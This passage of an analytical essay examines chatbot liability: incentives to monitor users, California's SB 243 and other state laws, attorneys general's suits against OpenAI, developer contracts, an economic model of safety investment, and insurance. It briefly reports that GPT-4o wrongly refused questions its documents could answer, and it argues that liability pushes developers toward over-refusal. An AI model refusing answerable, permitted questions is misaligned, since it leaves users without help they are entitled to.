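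The table uses invented numbers, with $100 million of yearly harm before any monitoring. If liability depends on what the company knew, a company that doesn't monitor pays for 10% of the harm. If it depends on what the company should have known, that company pays for 30%, because failing to monitor is itself careless. A company that monitors but ignores its flags pays for 30% of the remaining harm under either standard, and one that reviews them promptly pays for 15%.

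| Policy | Yearly cost | Harm that remains | Company's total cost if courts ask what it knew | Company's total cost if courts ask what it should have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $0 | $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| Flags that staff mostly ignore | $1 million | $70 million | $22 million | $22 million |
| Flags with prompt review | $8 million | $40 million | $14 million | $14 million |

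Under the "knew" standard, the company's cheapest option is not to monitor users, even though prompt review would prevent $60 million of harm for $8 million. Prompt review becomes the cheapest option under the "should have known" standard. Flags that staff mostly ignore are never the cheapest option, and they are the most expensive one under the "knew" standard.

American law has penalized online services for monitoring content before. In 1991 a federal judge ruled for the online service CompuServe in a libel case because it had no reason to know what a newsletter on its system said. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly to remove that penalty for moderation, but the statute may not cover text that a company's own model generates.

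Evidence from another field suggests that a "knew" standard doesn't always deter companies from monitoring users. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they know about but doesn't require them to search for it, and Google and Meta search voluntarily. Apple announced a plan to scan photos in 2021 and abandoned it the next year after privacy objections. Evidently reputation and users' expectations can outweigh the legal incentive, whether they push a company toward searching or away from it.

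Liability therefore rewards chatbot companies for not monitoring users under some legal claims but not others. Negligence and failure-to-warn claims usually depend on what the company should have known. In a design-defect claim, the lack of a monitor can be the defect, as Joshi alleges. Aiding and abetting usually requires actual knowledge, and punitive damages often depend on proving that the company consciously disregarded a danger, so stored flags hurt the company most on these two issues. Even then, deliberate ignorance is risky because courts often treat defendants who suspect the truth and avoid confirming it as if they knew it.

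The pending motions could affect how much developers monitor their users. OpenAI can argue that it could not have known of the danger in the Florida case, partly because its systems allegedly flagged nothing. That argument is harder to make about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because its systems detected enough to get the account banned. If the Florida suits fail for lack of knowledge while the Canadian victims win because staff had read the chats, other developers will have good reason to review fewer chats.

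### Privacy and false alarms

Neither column of the table includes the harm to innocent users. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. A classifier that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 25,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for 14 full-time employees, which a large developer could easily afford. But if the reviewers wrongly referred 1% of the innocent people to the police, they would report about 1,000 of them alongside at most 90 attackers.

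Under a broad duty to warn, liability would push developers to report too many people to the police. A needless police visit can be frightening, and dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, but the family of a murder victim is far more likely to win a large sum from the developer than the person who receives such a visit. Liability pushes developers to refuse too many questions for the same reason.

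People who expect to be reported may also stop confiding. The therapists in *Tarasoff* made that argument, and some evidence supports it. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states over time and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5%. Other differences between the states could explain part of that result, and it may not apply to chatbots. But a reporting rule could also lead to deaths if it drove troubled users away from a service that urged them to get help.

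Stored conversations can also reach many more people than the reviewer. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal Van Rootselaar's chats in full, though she allowed redactions of weapons instructions and references to third parties. Bot Mutiny reports that she was not persuaded that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of users' messages, applied to ChatGPT. Users' chats may therefore have less legal protection than their email.

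Deleting records sooner would protect privacy, and a company can usually do so under a routine policy until it expects a lawsuit. But a system that kept nothing for more than a month could not have detected the alleged rise in flags on Adam Raine's account between December and April. As a compromise, a company could keep a weekly count of flags for each account and delete the text of older messages, unless the count rose sharply enough to call for review.

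Banning an account costs less than reviewing it properly and leaves a clear record, but Van Rootselaar opened another one. OpenAI also says that after a series of safety responses, she complained about the newer model and wrote that she would use a different AI. Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%, according to the company, which cites this as evidence that its updates did not make violent content easier to get. If she did move to a competitor, the safeguard reduced OpenAI's part in whatever she did next but may not have made anyone in Tumbler Ridge safer.

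## Laws and state lawsuits that specify the safeguards

Under an open duty of care, a company must act reasonably, and a court decides afterwards what that required. A legislature can instead list the measures it wants. Companies then know whether they are complying, and regulators can check. But a company that complies can still cause harm, just as a driver can while keeping to the speed limit in thick fog.

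Since 2025, several American states have passed laws that list required safeguards for chatbots that people use as companions. Ten states have also sued OpenAI, largely over what it told the public about its safeguards.

### California's SB 243, clause by clause

California's SB 243 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, such as a furniture shop's returns chatbot. It probably covers ChatGPT, which remembers its users and talks with them about far more than work. The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the platform available to Californians. A developer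 that only rents its model to a companion app is not an operator.

**Disclosure.** The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise mistake it for a human. It must also tell every user that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. These disclosures cost operators almost nothing, but they would not have helped the many users who grew attached to a chatbot they knew was a machine.

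**Crisis protocol.** An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish details of it online. This is the law's most useful clause because it covers adults and makes the safeguard a condition of running the service. But it sets no minimum success rate. In the Common Sense Media tests described earlier, ChatGPT's teen version named a hotline in only 23% of the replies that called for one. The law's text leaves unclear whether each missed referral is a violation or whether an operator can comply with a protocol that often fails.

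**Minors.** An operator that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexual content, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The typical teenager would therefore never see the reminder, which is meant for the few who talk for hours. Those users can dismiss it and keep talking.

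The word "knows" also gives operators a reason not to find out who is under 18. A California State Senate analysis describes a follow-up bill that would change the threshold for the duties.

From 1 July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have, and the office will publish the data. A count of referrals is hard to interpret because it rises if more users are in distress, if the classifier improves, or if the chatbot starts showing a hotline to users who don't need it, such as people writing sad songs. The final text of the bill dropped more informative requirements that appeared in an earlier version, summarised by the California State Assembly. Operators would have had to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo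 regular independent audits with a public summary of the results.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The legal fees may matter more than the $1,000 because they give lawyers a reason to take small claims. But a teenager who missed a break reminder has not obviously been injured, and a bereaved family must still show that the violation caused the death.

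Under the last clause, the law "shall not be construed to relieve an operator" of any other legal duty, so a company that follows every item on the list can still lose a negligence case.

### New York, Washington and a bill that California rejected

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It too requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Its reminders, required at least every three hours, go to adults as well as minors, but say only that the user is not talking to a human. Users can't sue under the law, but the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million for a full year of violations. That could ruin a small companion app but would hardly affect OpenAI's budget.

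Washington's HB 2225, passed in 2026 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter. It requires hourly reminders for minors, forbids manipulative techniques for keeping them emotionally engaged, and lets users sue under the state's consumer protection act. The ban on manipulation addresses the excessive agreement and dependence that families complain about, which a hotline message does not. The ban is also much harder to follow because engineers must judge when warmth becomes manipulation, so it works more like a duty of care.

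A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for children unless they were not foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025, the day he signed SB 243, because he thought it could amount to a ban on chatbots for minors. His worry was reasonable, since no developer can show that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply.

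### What a breach or compliance proves in court

A law that lists required safeguards can help people who sue under ordinary negligence law. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety law can establish carelessness if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened and to protect a group that includes the victim. In California, the violation creates a presumption of carelessness, which the defendant can rebut by showing that it did what a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have done.

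Suppose the law requires a companion app to have a crisis protocol, but the app has none, and a user kills himself after telling it that he wants to die. His family would not need an expert to describe what a reasonable operator does. Mark Walters lacked that evidence in his defamation case against OpenAI. The family would still need to prove that the lack of a protocol caused his death. If a protocol would have prevented 40% of similar deaths, they would have difficulty showing that it would more likely than not have saved him.

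Complying with a safety statute helps a company less than violating one hurts it. American courts generally treat such a statute as a minimum, so obeying it is evidence of care but not conclusive proof. Some states give manufacturers of certain products more protection. Texas, for example, presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal safety standard for the relevant risk, although the claimant can argue that the standard was inadequate. As Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* points out, no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for or guard against harm to children, so they can't currently use that presumption for such harm. Under the EU directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption that the product is defective.

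This asymmetry gives a company good reason to do everything on the list and some reason to do more. How much more depends on whether juries in practice treat compliance as enough. If they usually do, the list becomes the standard, and firms will stop there for the reason given in Shavell's model.

### Safe harbours tied to recognised standards

Several state laws include a safe harbour, which gives a company a legal defence if it follows the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the framework, an organisation sets up oversight of its AI and identifies, measures and manages the risks. A company can follow it without meeting any performance threshold, such as a maximum error rate.

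The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or violence, among other things. A company has a defence if it discovers its violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. It also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar framework. The defences reward companies for looking for problems, unlike a rule that makes them liable only for what they know. But few chatbot developers intend to encourage suicide, so few would need the defences.

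Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots is closer to a safe harbour for runtime safeguards. It offers a defence against accusations of unlawful practice, but only to a supplier that files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must cover the involvement of licensed therapists, testing, and the response to a user at risk of harm. Colorado's 2024 AI act, as originally passed, also offered a defence based on the NIST framework, but that defence covered systems that make decisions about matters such as jobs and loans.

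None of these laws gives a chatbot developer a general defence against a family's negligence or product claim. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence in tort suits over data breaches if their security programme followed a recognised framework. A similar defence for chatbots would be riskier, because security frameworks include many specific controls that an auditor can inspect, whereas nobody has a settled method for making a chatbot less agreeable to a deluded user. A defence based on NIST's framework could therefore reward companies for keeping a risk register and oversight committee minutes, much as judges have credited employers' grievance procedures without asking whether they worked.

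### The state suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general don't need a new AI statute to sue, because they can use consumer protection laws, which prohibit unfair and deceptive business practices. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states would adapt the legal theories in Kentucky's chatbot suit, and they have since used similar ones against OpenAI.

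Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten counts against OpenAI, nine of which also name its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the ten rely on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraud and public nuisance, which is harm to the health or comfort of a whole community.

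In its complaint, Florida cites OpenAI's page on parental controls and rejects what it says. The state also calls the slogan "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" false. PPC Land quotes another advertisement, which assured parents of "always-on teen safety protections". Florida objects as well to OpenAI's description of safety as core to its mission, to Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to a team of experts with doctorates, and to advertisements that showed ChatGPT helping to run a farm without mentioning that it makes mistakes. It counts the chatbot's use of "I" as a false claim to be human.

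These allegations vary in strength. To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, Florida cites a study that found errors in about 45% of AI answers about the news, but the study covered several chatbots and provides little evidence about whether teenagers are safe. The allegation about the teenager slogan is stronger, because researchers can test the slogan by posing as teenagers. OpenAI can reply that by saying "helps keep", it promised to improve safety, not guarantee it.

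Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found large identical passages in the complaints, and the states share lawyers. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. Their examples include the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app and a pledge, which they say it broke, to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

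Some legal theories differ among the eight. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Arizona's include false statements about human oversight, hidden use of flattery to foster dependence, and unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Arkansas adds negligence, defective design and a claim under its children's privacy law. Montana uses its general privacy law, which restricts design features that significantly extend a minor's use of a service without consent. Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents.

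Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and its children's online safety law, the SCOPE Act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the petition alleges that ChatGPT "functions unreliably while falsely representing that reliability", the same words that Florida used. Neither count relies on the state's AI governance act, so that act's NIST defence does not apply to them. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, who owns an OpenAI competitor, was funding the Senate campaign of the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton. This funding is a reason to read the petition sceptically, but it does not affect whether OpenAI's advertisements were true.

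The table compares the states' demands. The Florida row includes a September request described in Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The eight states' demands come from Zweifel-Keegan and Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), and the $50,000 figure comes from Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Texas's demands come from WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026).

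| Suit | Money sought | Orders sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Up to $10,000 per wilful violation, plus damages | Parental consent before collecting data from children under 13; an end to misleading safety claims; no new models without third-party guardrails; no minors on ChatGPT |
| Eight states | Civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, plus damages | Stronger user protections; deletion of data; in some suits, limits on testing advanced models or developing self-improving ones |
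| Texas | $10,000 per violation | No minors on ChatGPT; independent safety reviews |

Few of these demands specify what an engineer should change in a conversation. In its product liability claim, Florida says OpenAI could have built ChatGPT "without the harm-causing features", but that phrase doesn't describe a specific design. The demands are clearer about who may use the chatbot and who should check it. An order keeping minors off ChatGPT would depend on a working age check, and OpenAI's has not worked well in outside tests.

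The possible penalties are large because they apply to each violation. If a court found a slogan deceptive and counted one violation for each of 100,000 teenagers in Florida, the maximum would be $1 billion. A judge could count far fewer violations, such as one per advertisement. The states also avoid the causation problem that families face. For the deception counts, Florida must show that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment, but it doesn't have to show that a better crisis protocol would have saved a particular person.

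OpenAI is probably worried about the comparison with Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. A settlement like this specifies safeguards for one company. Levy reports that Meta soon urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI has already asked for policies that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

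### How deception law can discourage disclosure

A company accused of deception can make its claims match its product by improving the safeguard or, at much lower cost, by promising less.

Suppose a crisis protocol works in 90% of the conversations that need it. If the company advertises that its chatbot keeps teenagers safe, an attorney general can cite the other 10% as evidence against that claim. If it publishes the 90% figure, the statement is true, but the next family to sue will quote the failure rate, as the Raines did with OpenAI's published score of 73.5% for self-harm instructions in longer conversations. A statement that the company takes safety seriously tells parents the least, but it also carries the least legal risk, because courts usually treat vague boasts as claims that no reasonable person relies on.

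Specific commitments carry a similar risk. The eight states cite OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research as evidence of deception. If OpenAI broke the pledge, the allegation seems fair to anyone who relied on it. But a developer that made no such pledge and spent less on safety would face no equivalent allegation.

Regulators can also compare a company's marketing with its internal records. On the day the eight states sued, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for marketing materials and documents about safeguards and security incidents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. Lawyers at both companies will presumably review the next safety announcement more carefully, which should remove some useful statements along with false ones.

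Companies still have commercial reasons to advertise their safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its reply to the October suits, said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections". An attorney general could test this, another safety claim, against competitors' products. OpenAI added that no system can be perfect, the sort of qualification that the advertisements in Florida's complaint allegedly lacked.

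Promising less protects a company only partly, because unfairness claims don't depend on what the company said. Florida must show that a practice caused substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury, and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh it. This resembles Hand's test, applied to millions of users at once. A state can also sue over an omission if the company hid a danger that consumers would have wanted to know about.

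Laws that require publication also help, up to a point. SB 243 requires operators in California to publish their crisis protocols, but a published protocol is also a statement to consumers. If it promises human review within an hour and the review takes a day, the operator may also have broken consumer protection law. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise publishing the shortest protocol that satisfies SB 243. Something similar happened with privacy policies, which California has required of commercial websites since 2004. Regulators punished companies that broke their policies, and many companies responded by writing policies too broad to violate.

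A better rule would require every operator to publish the same measurements, taken by an outside tester. Companies could not then withhold embarrassing results, and parents could compare products. The audits that California dropped from SB 243 could have brought the law closer to this.

### The dispute over what should come next

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to impose a duty of care towards minors. Developers and deployers would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, test their chatbots for child safety and publish the results. The group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary commitments, and cites a finding that large AI companies kept only half of those they made to the White House in 2023.

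Supporters of a duty of care also argue that lists of required safeguards become outdated. A reminder every three hours made some sense for an app that a teenager opens and closes, but it makes less sense for an assistant that remembers everything and sends messages first. Companies can also meet the listed requirements in ways that defeat their purpose, for instance by showing a hotline message above a reply that discusses suicide methods. A duty of care would cover both cases without a new law.

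But a duty of care depends on lawsuits to enforce it. The group's leading example, Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, while its technology seemed likely to remain in use under licence. A family that wins a claim against a bankrupt company may collect little. Because the proposal's testing requirement applies before anyone dies, it would matter more in such cases.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would rely more on lawsuits. It would define AI systems as products under federal law, so judges would no longer have to decide case by case whether they are products. People could sue a developer for careless design, inadequate warnings, an unreasonably dangerous defect or breach of an express warranty, which is a specific factual promise about a product. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue,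 and states could keep stronger laws. Because companies could be sued over express warranties, this bill too would give them a reason to describe their safeguards carefully.

Hawley has also proposed a much simpler rule. The GUARD Act, which he and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. The ban would remove harmless uses along with harmful ones, and teenagers who lied about their age would get the adult version.

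Supporters of safe harbours object that a vague duty makes companies refuse useful requests. They also argue that it favours large firms, which can afford years of litigation over what "reasonable" means, while a start-up may not launch at all. The first argument fits what economists predict when courts are unpredictable and damages are high. The second is less certain, because OpenAI has more users who could sue it and more money to lose. If a safe harbour required expensive certification, OpenAI could also afford it more easily than a start-up could.

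Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a bill from June 2025, shows how a safe harbour could encourage disclosure. It would protect AI developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve clients, provided that the developers publish documents describing how the model works, its limits and the instructions it follows. Developers would gain this protection by publishing information that deception law gives them reasons to withhold. The bill would not cover a teenager talking to ChatGPT, where protection from lawsuits would be hardest to justify because no professional is involved.

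A legislature can combine regulation with liability, and Shavell showed in a 1984 article that using both can work better than using either alone. Regulation sets a minimum for firms that are too poor to pay damages or unlikely to be sued, and liability gives other firms a reason to exceed it. The minimum can then be lower than under regulation alone, which spares low-risk firms from measures they don't need. SB 243 follows this structure by imposing a short list of requirements and leaving all other legal claims available. Its main weakness is that it requires operators to have a crisis protocol and report how often they show a referral, but not to report how often the protocol fails.

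## How contracts and insurance move the cost between firms

A deployer that has to pay for its chatbot's mistake can try to recover the money from the developer or an insurer. Whoever bears the final cost has the strongest financial reason to buy a safeguard, but may have little control over the error. Most deployers, for instance, rent their models and can't retrain them.

### Following a $1 million claim

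Suppose a shopper asks the furniture shop's chatbot whether a tall bookcase needs to be fixed to the wall. The chatbot says it doesn't, although the assembly instructions require it. The bookcase falls on her, and she claims $1 million from the shop. Over the past year, the shop paid OpenAI $40,000 to use the model behind the chatbot.

Under the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI supplies its services "as is", promising only that they will broadly match their documentation. The business using the model is "solely responsible" for checking that the outputs are accurate enough for its purposes. The shop would therefore struggle to show that OpenAI had broken the agreement. Even if it succeeded, a liability cap would normally limit its damages to the previous twelve months' fees, or $40,000. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

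The agreement also contains indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. OpenAI's indemnity covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property, such as copyright, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend it to the model's outputs. Neither document extends it to injuries or defamation. The shop's indemnity to OpenAI is much wider and covers any claim related to the shop's application. The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so if the shopper sued OpenAI and won, the shop could owe OpenAI the full $1 million plus legal fees. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, recorded a change in May 2026 that removed the word "defend" from this kind of indemnity, so the shop's current obligation may be narrower.

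Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar cap and also limit the developer's indemnity to intellectual property claims. The deployer must cover claims over breaches of Anthropic's usage policy and claims related to "Inputs or other data". The shopper's question is an input, so Anthropic could argue that the clause covers almost any conversation. A court might instead limit it to cases where the input itself caused the legal problem.

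The shopper signed neither agreement, so the caps don't limit what she can claim from a developer. A court could also divide fault between the shop and OpenAI, as Mukherjee and Chang propose. But under the indemnity, the shop could then have to pay OpenAI's share.

The table shows where the $1 million could end up, leaving out legal costs and any excess on the shop's insurance. The last two rows assume that the shop has only $200,000.

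| Situation | Shop's loss | OpenAI's loss | Insurer's loss | Shopper receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop liable, insurance covers the claim | $0 | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Shop liable, insurance excludes AI | $1 million | $0 | $0 | $1 million |
| Poor shop liable, insurance excludes AI | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| OpenAI liable, poor shop owes it an indemnity, insurance excludes AI | $200,000 | $800,000 | $0 | $1 million |

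In these examples, OpenAI loses money only when a court holds it liable and the shop can't afford the indemnity. That gives a developer some reason to check whether its customers are solvent or insured, but such a check doesn't show whether their chatbots are safe.

### What users sign away

People who use ChatGPT directly have a contract with its developer, OpenAI. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), they accept that they rely on the chatbot's output at their "sole risk". The terms cap OpenAI's liability at $100 or the user's payments over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Someone who had paid $20 a month for the past year could recover at most $240 of a $1 million loss.

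The cap is unlikely to be very effective against a serious injury claim. It applies only as far as the law allows, and California courts, for example, generally won't enforce a waiver of liability for gross negligence. It also doesn't bind people who never used ChatGPT, such as Suzanne Adams.

OpenAI's rules on disputes probably matter more for small losses. Users must go to arbitration instead of a jury trial unless they opt out within 30 days of creating an account. They can still use small claims court, but they can't bring a class action, which could combine many small losses into one lawsuit large enough to affect OpenAI's budget.

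### The safeguards that developers require

Developers also use their contracts to require safeguards. Anthropic requires deployers to warn users that factual statements may be false and shouldn't be relied on without checking. Deployers must also consider whether a person should review the outputs. The shop can meet the first requirement with a line under the chat window, however often its chatbot is wrong. The second could prevent injuries, but it lets the shop decide when review is appropriate.

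OpenAI's indemnity gives deployers a more useful incentive, though it covers only intellectual property claims. A deployer loses the indemnity for outputs if it disabled, ignored or failed to use OpenAI's relevant "citation, filtering or safety features". A developer could offer to share injury claims on the same condition. The deployer would then have a financial reason to switch on a filter, and the developer would have a reason to make sure it worked.

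### Who can prevent the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should usually place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For the bookcase, who that is depends on what went wrong. If the assembly instructions were missing from the search index, the shop could have added them in minutes, while OpenAI had no way of knowing which bookcases need a bracket. Air Canada was in a similar position in *Moffatt*, because it wrote the fare rule that its chatbot got wrong. The deployer is also the firm that can pass a safety question to its staff.

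If the search found the instructions but the model's answer contradicted them, OpenAI would be better placed than the shop to fix this, because one improvement to the model could help thousands of deployers. A shop that sees a single failure can't tell whether it was a one-off or part of a pattern, but it could still catch some of these errors by testing the chatbot on common safety questions or adding a checker.

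The developer can compare failures across many deployers, but its contracts restrict how it can use them. OpenAI agrees not to use business customers' content to improve its services without their consent, and Anthropic agrees not to train models on its business customers' content. These promises protect confidential data, but they also mean that a deployer's failures may never lead to improvements in the model unless somebody reports them. By contrast, OpenAI can use ordinary ChatGPT conversations to improve its services unless the user opts out.

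Standard contracts leave a shop that uses a chatbot with most of the cost of errors, even though the model's developer could sometimes prevent them more cheaply. The shop could pay the developer for a safer model if bargaining were easy, but a shop that accepts standard terms online has little opportunity to negotiate.

### A model of deployers and their developer

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses what happens when firms can bargain. One developer supplies a language model to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers wrong advice about cancelling a booking. The firms move in this order:

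1. The developer chooses how much safety data to train its model on.
2. Each deployer bargains with the developer over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers decide how much to sell, which sets their prices.

At each step, the firms take the later steps into account. A deployer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/N^β

where N is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is the extra cost from having too little data, and β measures how quickly more data reduces that cost. If b is $1 and β is 0.5, errors add 10 cents to each sale with 100 examples and 1 cent with 10,000.

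The effective amount of data is N = k + n^ρ, where k is the number of examples the deployer has, n is the number the developer has, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The developer's examples count for less because they aren't about travel bookings. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples count as much as 100 of the deployer's.

A deployer adds data until the last example costs as much as it saves. If each example costs λ, and A is the rate at which the deployer's profit falls as its unit cost rises, this happens at

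N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

The developer's data normally replaces data the deployers would otherwise buy. If the developer supplies more, each deployer buys less and stops at the same total, N. The total rises only once the developer supplies so much that the deployers buy none.

### Why deployers and developers invest different amounts

A travel agency that makes its chatbot safer lowers its own costs and can take customers from its rivals. The agency gains from those customers, but the rivals' losses mostly offset that gain across the industry. Competing deployers therefore invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five deployers, moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and β at 0.5, Tsoy's formulas imply that they accumulate about 76% more effective data than the amount that would maximise that total.

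With the same numbers, the deployers still have about 4.5% less data than would maximise profits and customers' benefits together, so they aren't investing too much for society. That benchmark leaves out the harm customers suffer from errors, which Tsoy adds in an appendix. Including it usually strengthens the case for safety when more data can prevent most of the harm. If most of the harm is unavoidable, the effect can reverse, because a cheaper product attracts more customers and exposes more of them to errors. More competition can also make safety worse by reducing profits so much that each deployer invests less.

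The developer may invest too little in data because its data helps every deployer, but bargaining gives it only part of the gain, through higher fees. If it receives half of the gain through a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5, it supplies only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the deployers still add data of their own. The deployers would be better off if they all paid for more data, but each negotiates separately after the developer has already invested. In the model, fees based on usage make the underinvestment worse because they raise the cost of each chat and reduce use of the chatbot.

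Larger damages may not lead the developer to invest more in safety data. If courts make deployers pay more for errors, the deployers collect more data themselves. As long as they are still adding their own, the developer's data saves them only the cost of collecting it, so the developer's investment doesn't change. Larger damages would affect its investment only if it were already supplying all the safety data.

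### Minimum standards and developer liability

A regulator could set a minimum level of safety for each deployer's finished chatbot. This would have an effect only if the minimum were higher than what deployers already achieve, in which case it would make the chatbots safer and would never reduce the developer's investment. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak safety rules could backfire, but Tsoy doesn't find this effect once competition and bargaining are part of the model.

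A moderate minimum standard for the developer's model would not make the finished chatbots safer if deployers are still adding their own data. They would respond to the safer model by adding less, so the public would get the same number of errors at a lower cost to industry. Only a standard strict enough to replace all the deployers' own data would make the chatbots safer. Either kind of standard can also be so costly that deployers stop using the model or the developer leaves the market.

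The main version of the model assumes that only deployers pay for errors. In an extension, Tsoy makes the developer liable too and lets it bargain with each deployer over safety data as well as the fee. If the law only moves part of the existing cost to the developer, the developer raises its fee by the same amount, and nobody's investment or profit changes. A new penalty encourages safety by making errors more expensive, but it also shrinks the market and weakens the firms' reasons to invest. The first effect is stronger if safety data can prevent most of the new cost.

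That result suggests the indemnity in the bookcase case might not affect safety, but the result depends on fees that reflect each deployer's risk. Anthropic charges its published prices unless a customer agrees otherwise, so a careful shop and a careless one would normally pay the same for each unit of text. A shop that can't afford a $1 million judgment also won't pay for the full risk, which is the problem Shavell identified in firms with too few assets. For shops like these, making the developer liable could improve safety even though it makes no difference in Tsoy's model.

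The model also has no data from real firms, assumes that deployers are similar, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It fits wrong cancellation advice much better than a death after months of conversation. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce standards perfectly and that extra safety data never makes a chatbot less useful. In the tests, GPT-4o wrongly refused questions that its documents could answer, which suggests that real safeguards are harder to tune. Human handover fits the model poorly too, because a shop pays for it every time someone asks for help.

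### How an insurer could reward a safeguard

An insurer can solve part of the pricing problem because it can charge each deployer according to its risk. Suppose 1% of shops like the one in the example face a $1 million claim each year, and a $5,000 checker reduces that to 0.4%. The insurer expects to pay $10,000 a year for a shop without the checker and $4,000 for a shop with it. If it adds 30% for its own costs and profit, it charges $13,000 or $5,200. Buying the checker therefore saves the shop $7,800 a year in premiums, which is more than the checker costs.

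If the insurer charges every shop the same premium, a fully insured shop saves nothing by using the checker and has less reason to take care, a problem economists call moral hazard. Making the shop pay the first $100,000 of any claim helps only a little. The checker then reduces the shop's expected share from $1,000 to $400 a year, and that $600 saving is far less than the checker costs.

To offer the discount, the insurer has to know that the checker works and that the shop keeps it running, but it has little claims history. Checks used in other kinds of insurance may not help much either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports that standard cybersecurity controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. The article features Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, so she benefits if insurers think they need new evidence.

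### What insurers have done instead

Until recently, most policies did not mention AI. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", because a general policy may cover an AI loss by not excluding it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies covered hacking losses they had never priced. Insurers responded by adding exclusions and selling separate cyber policies.

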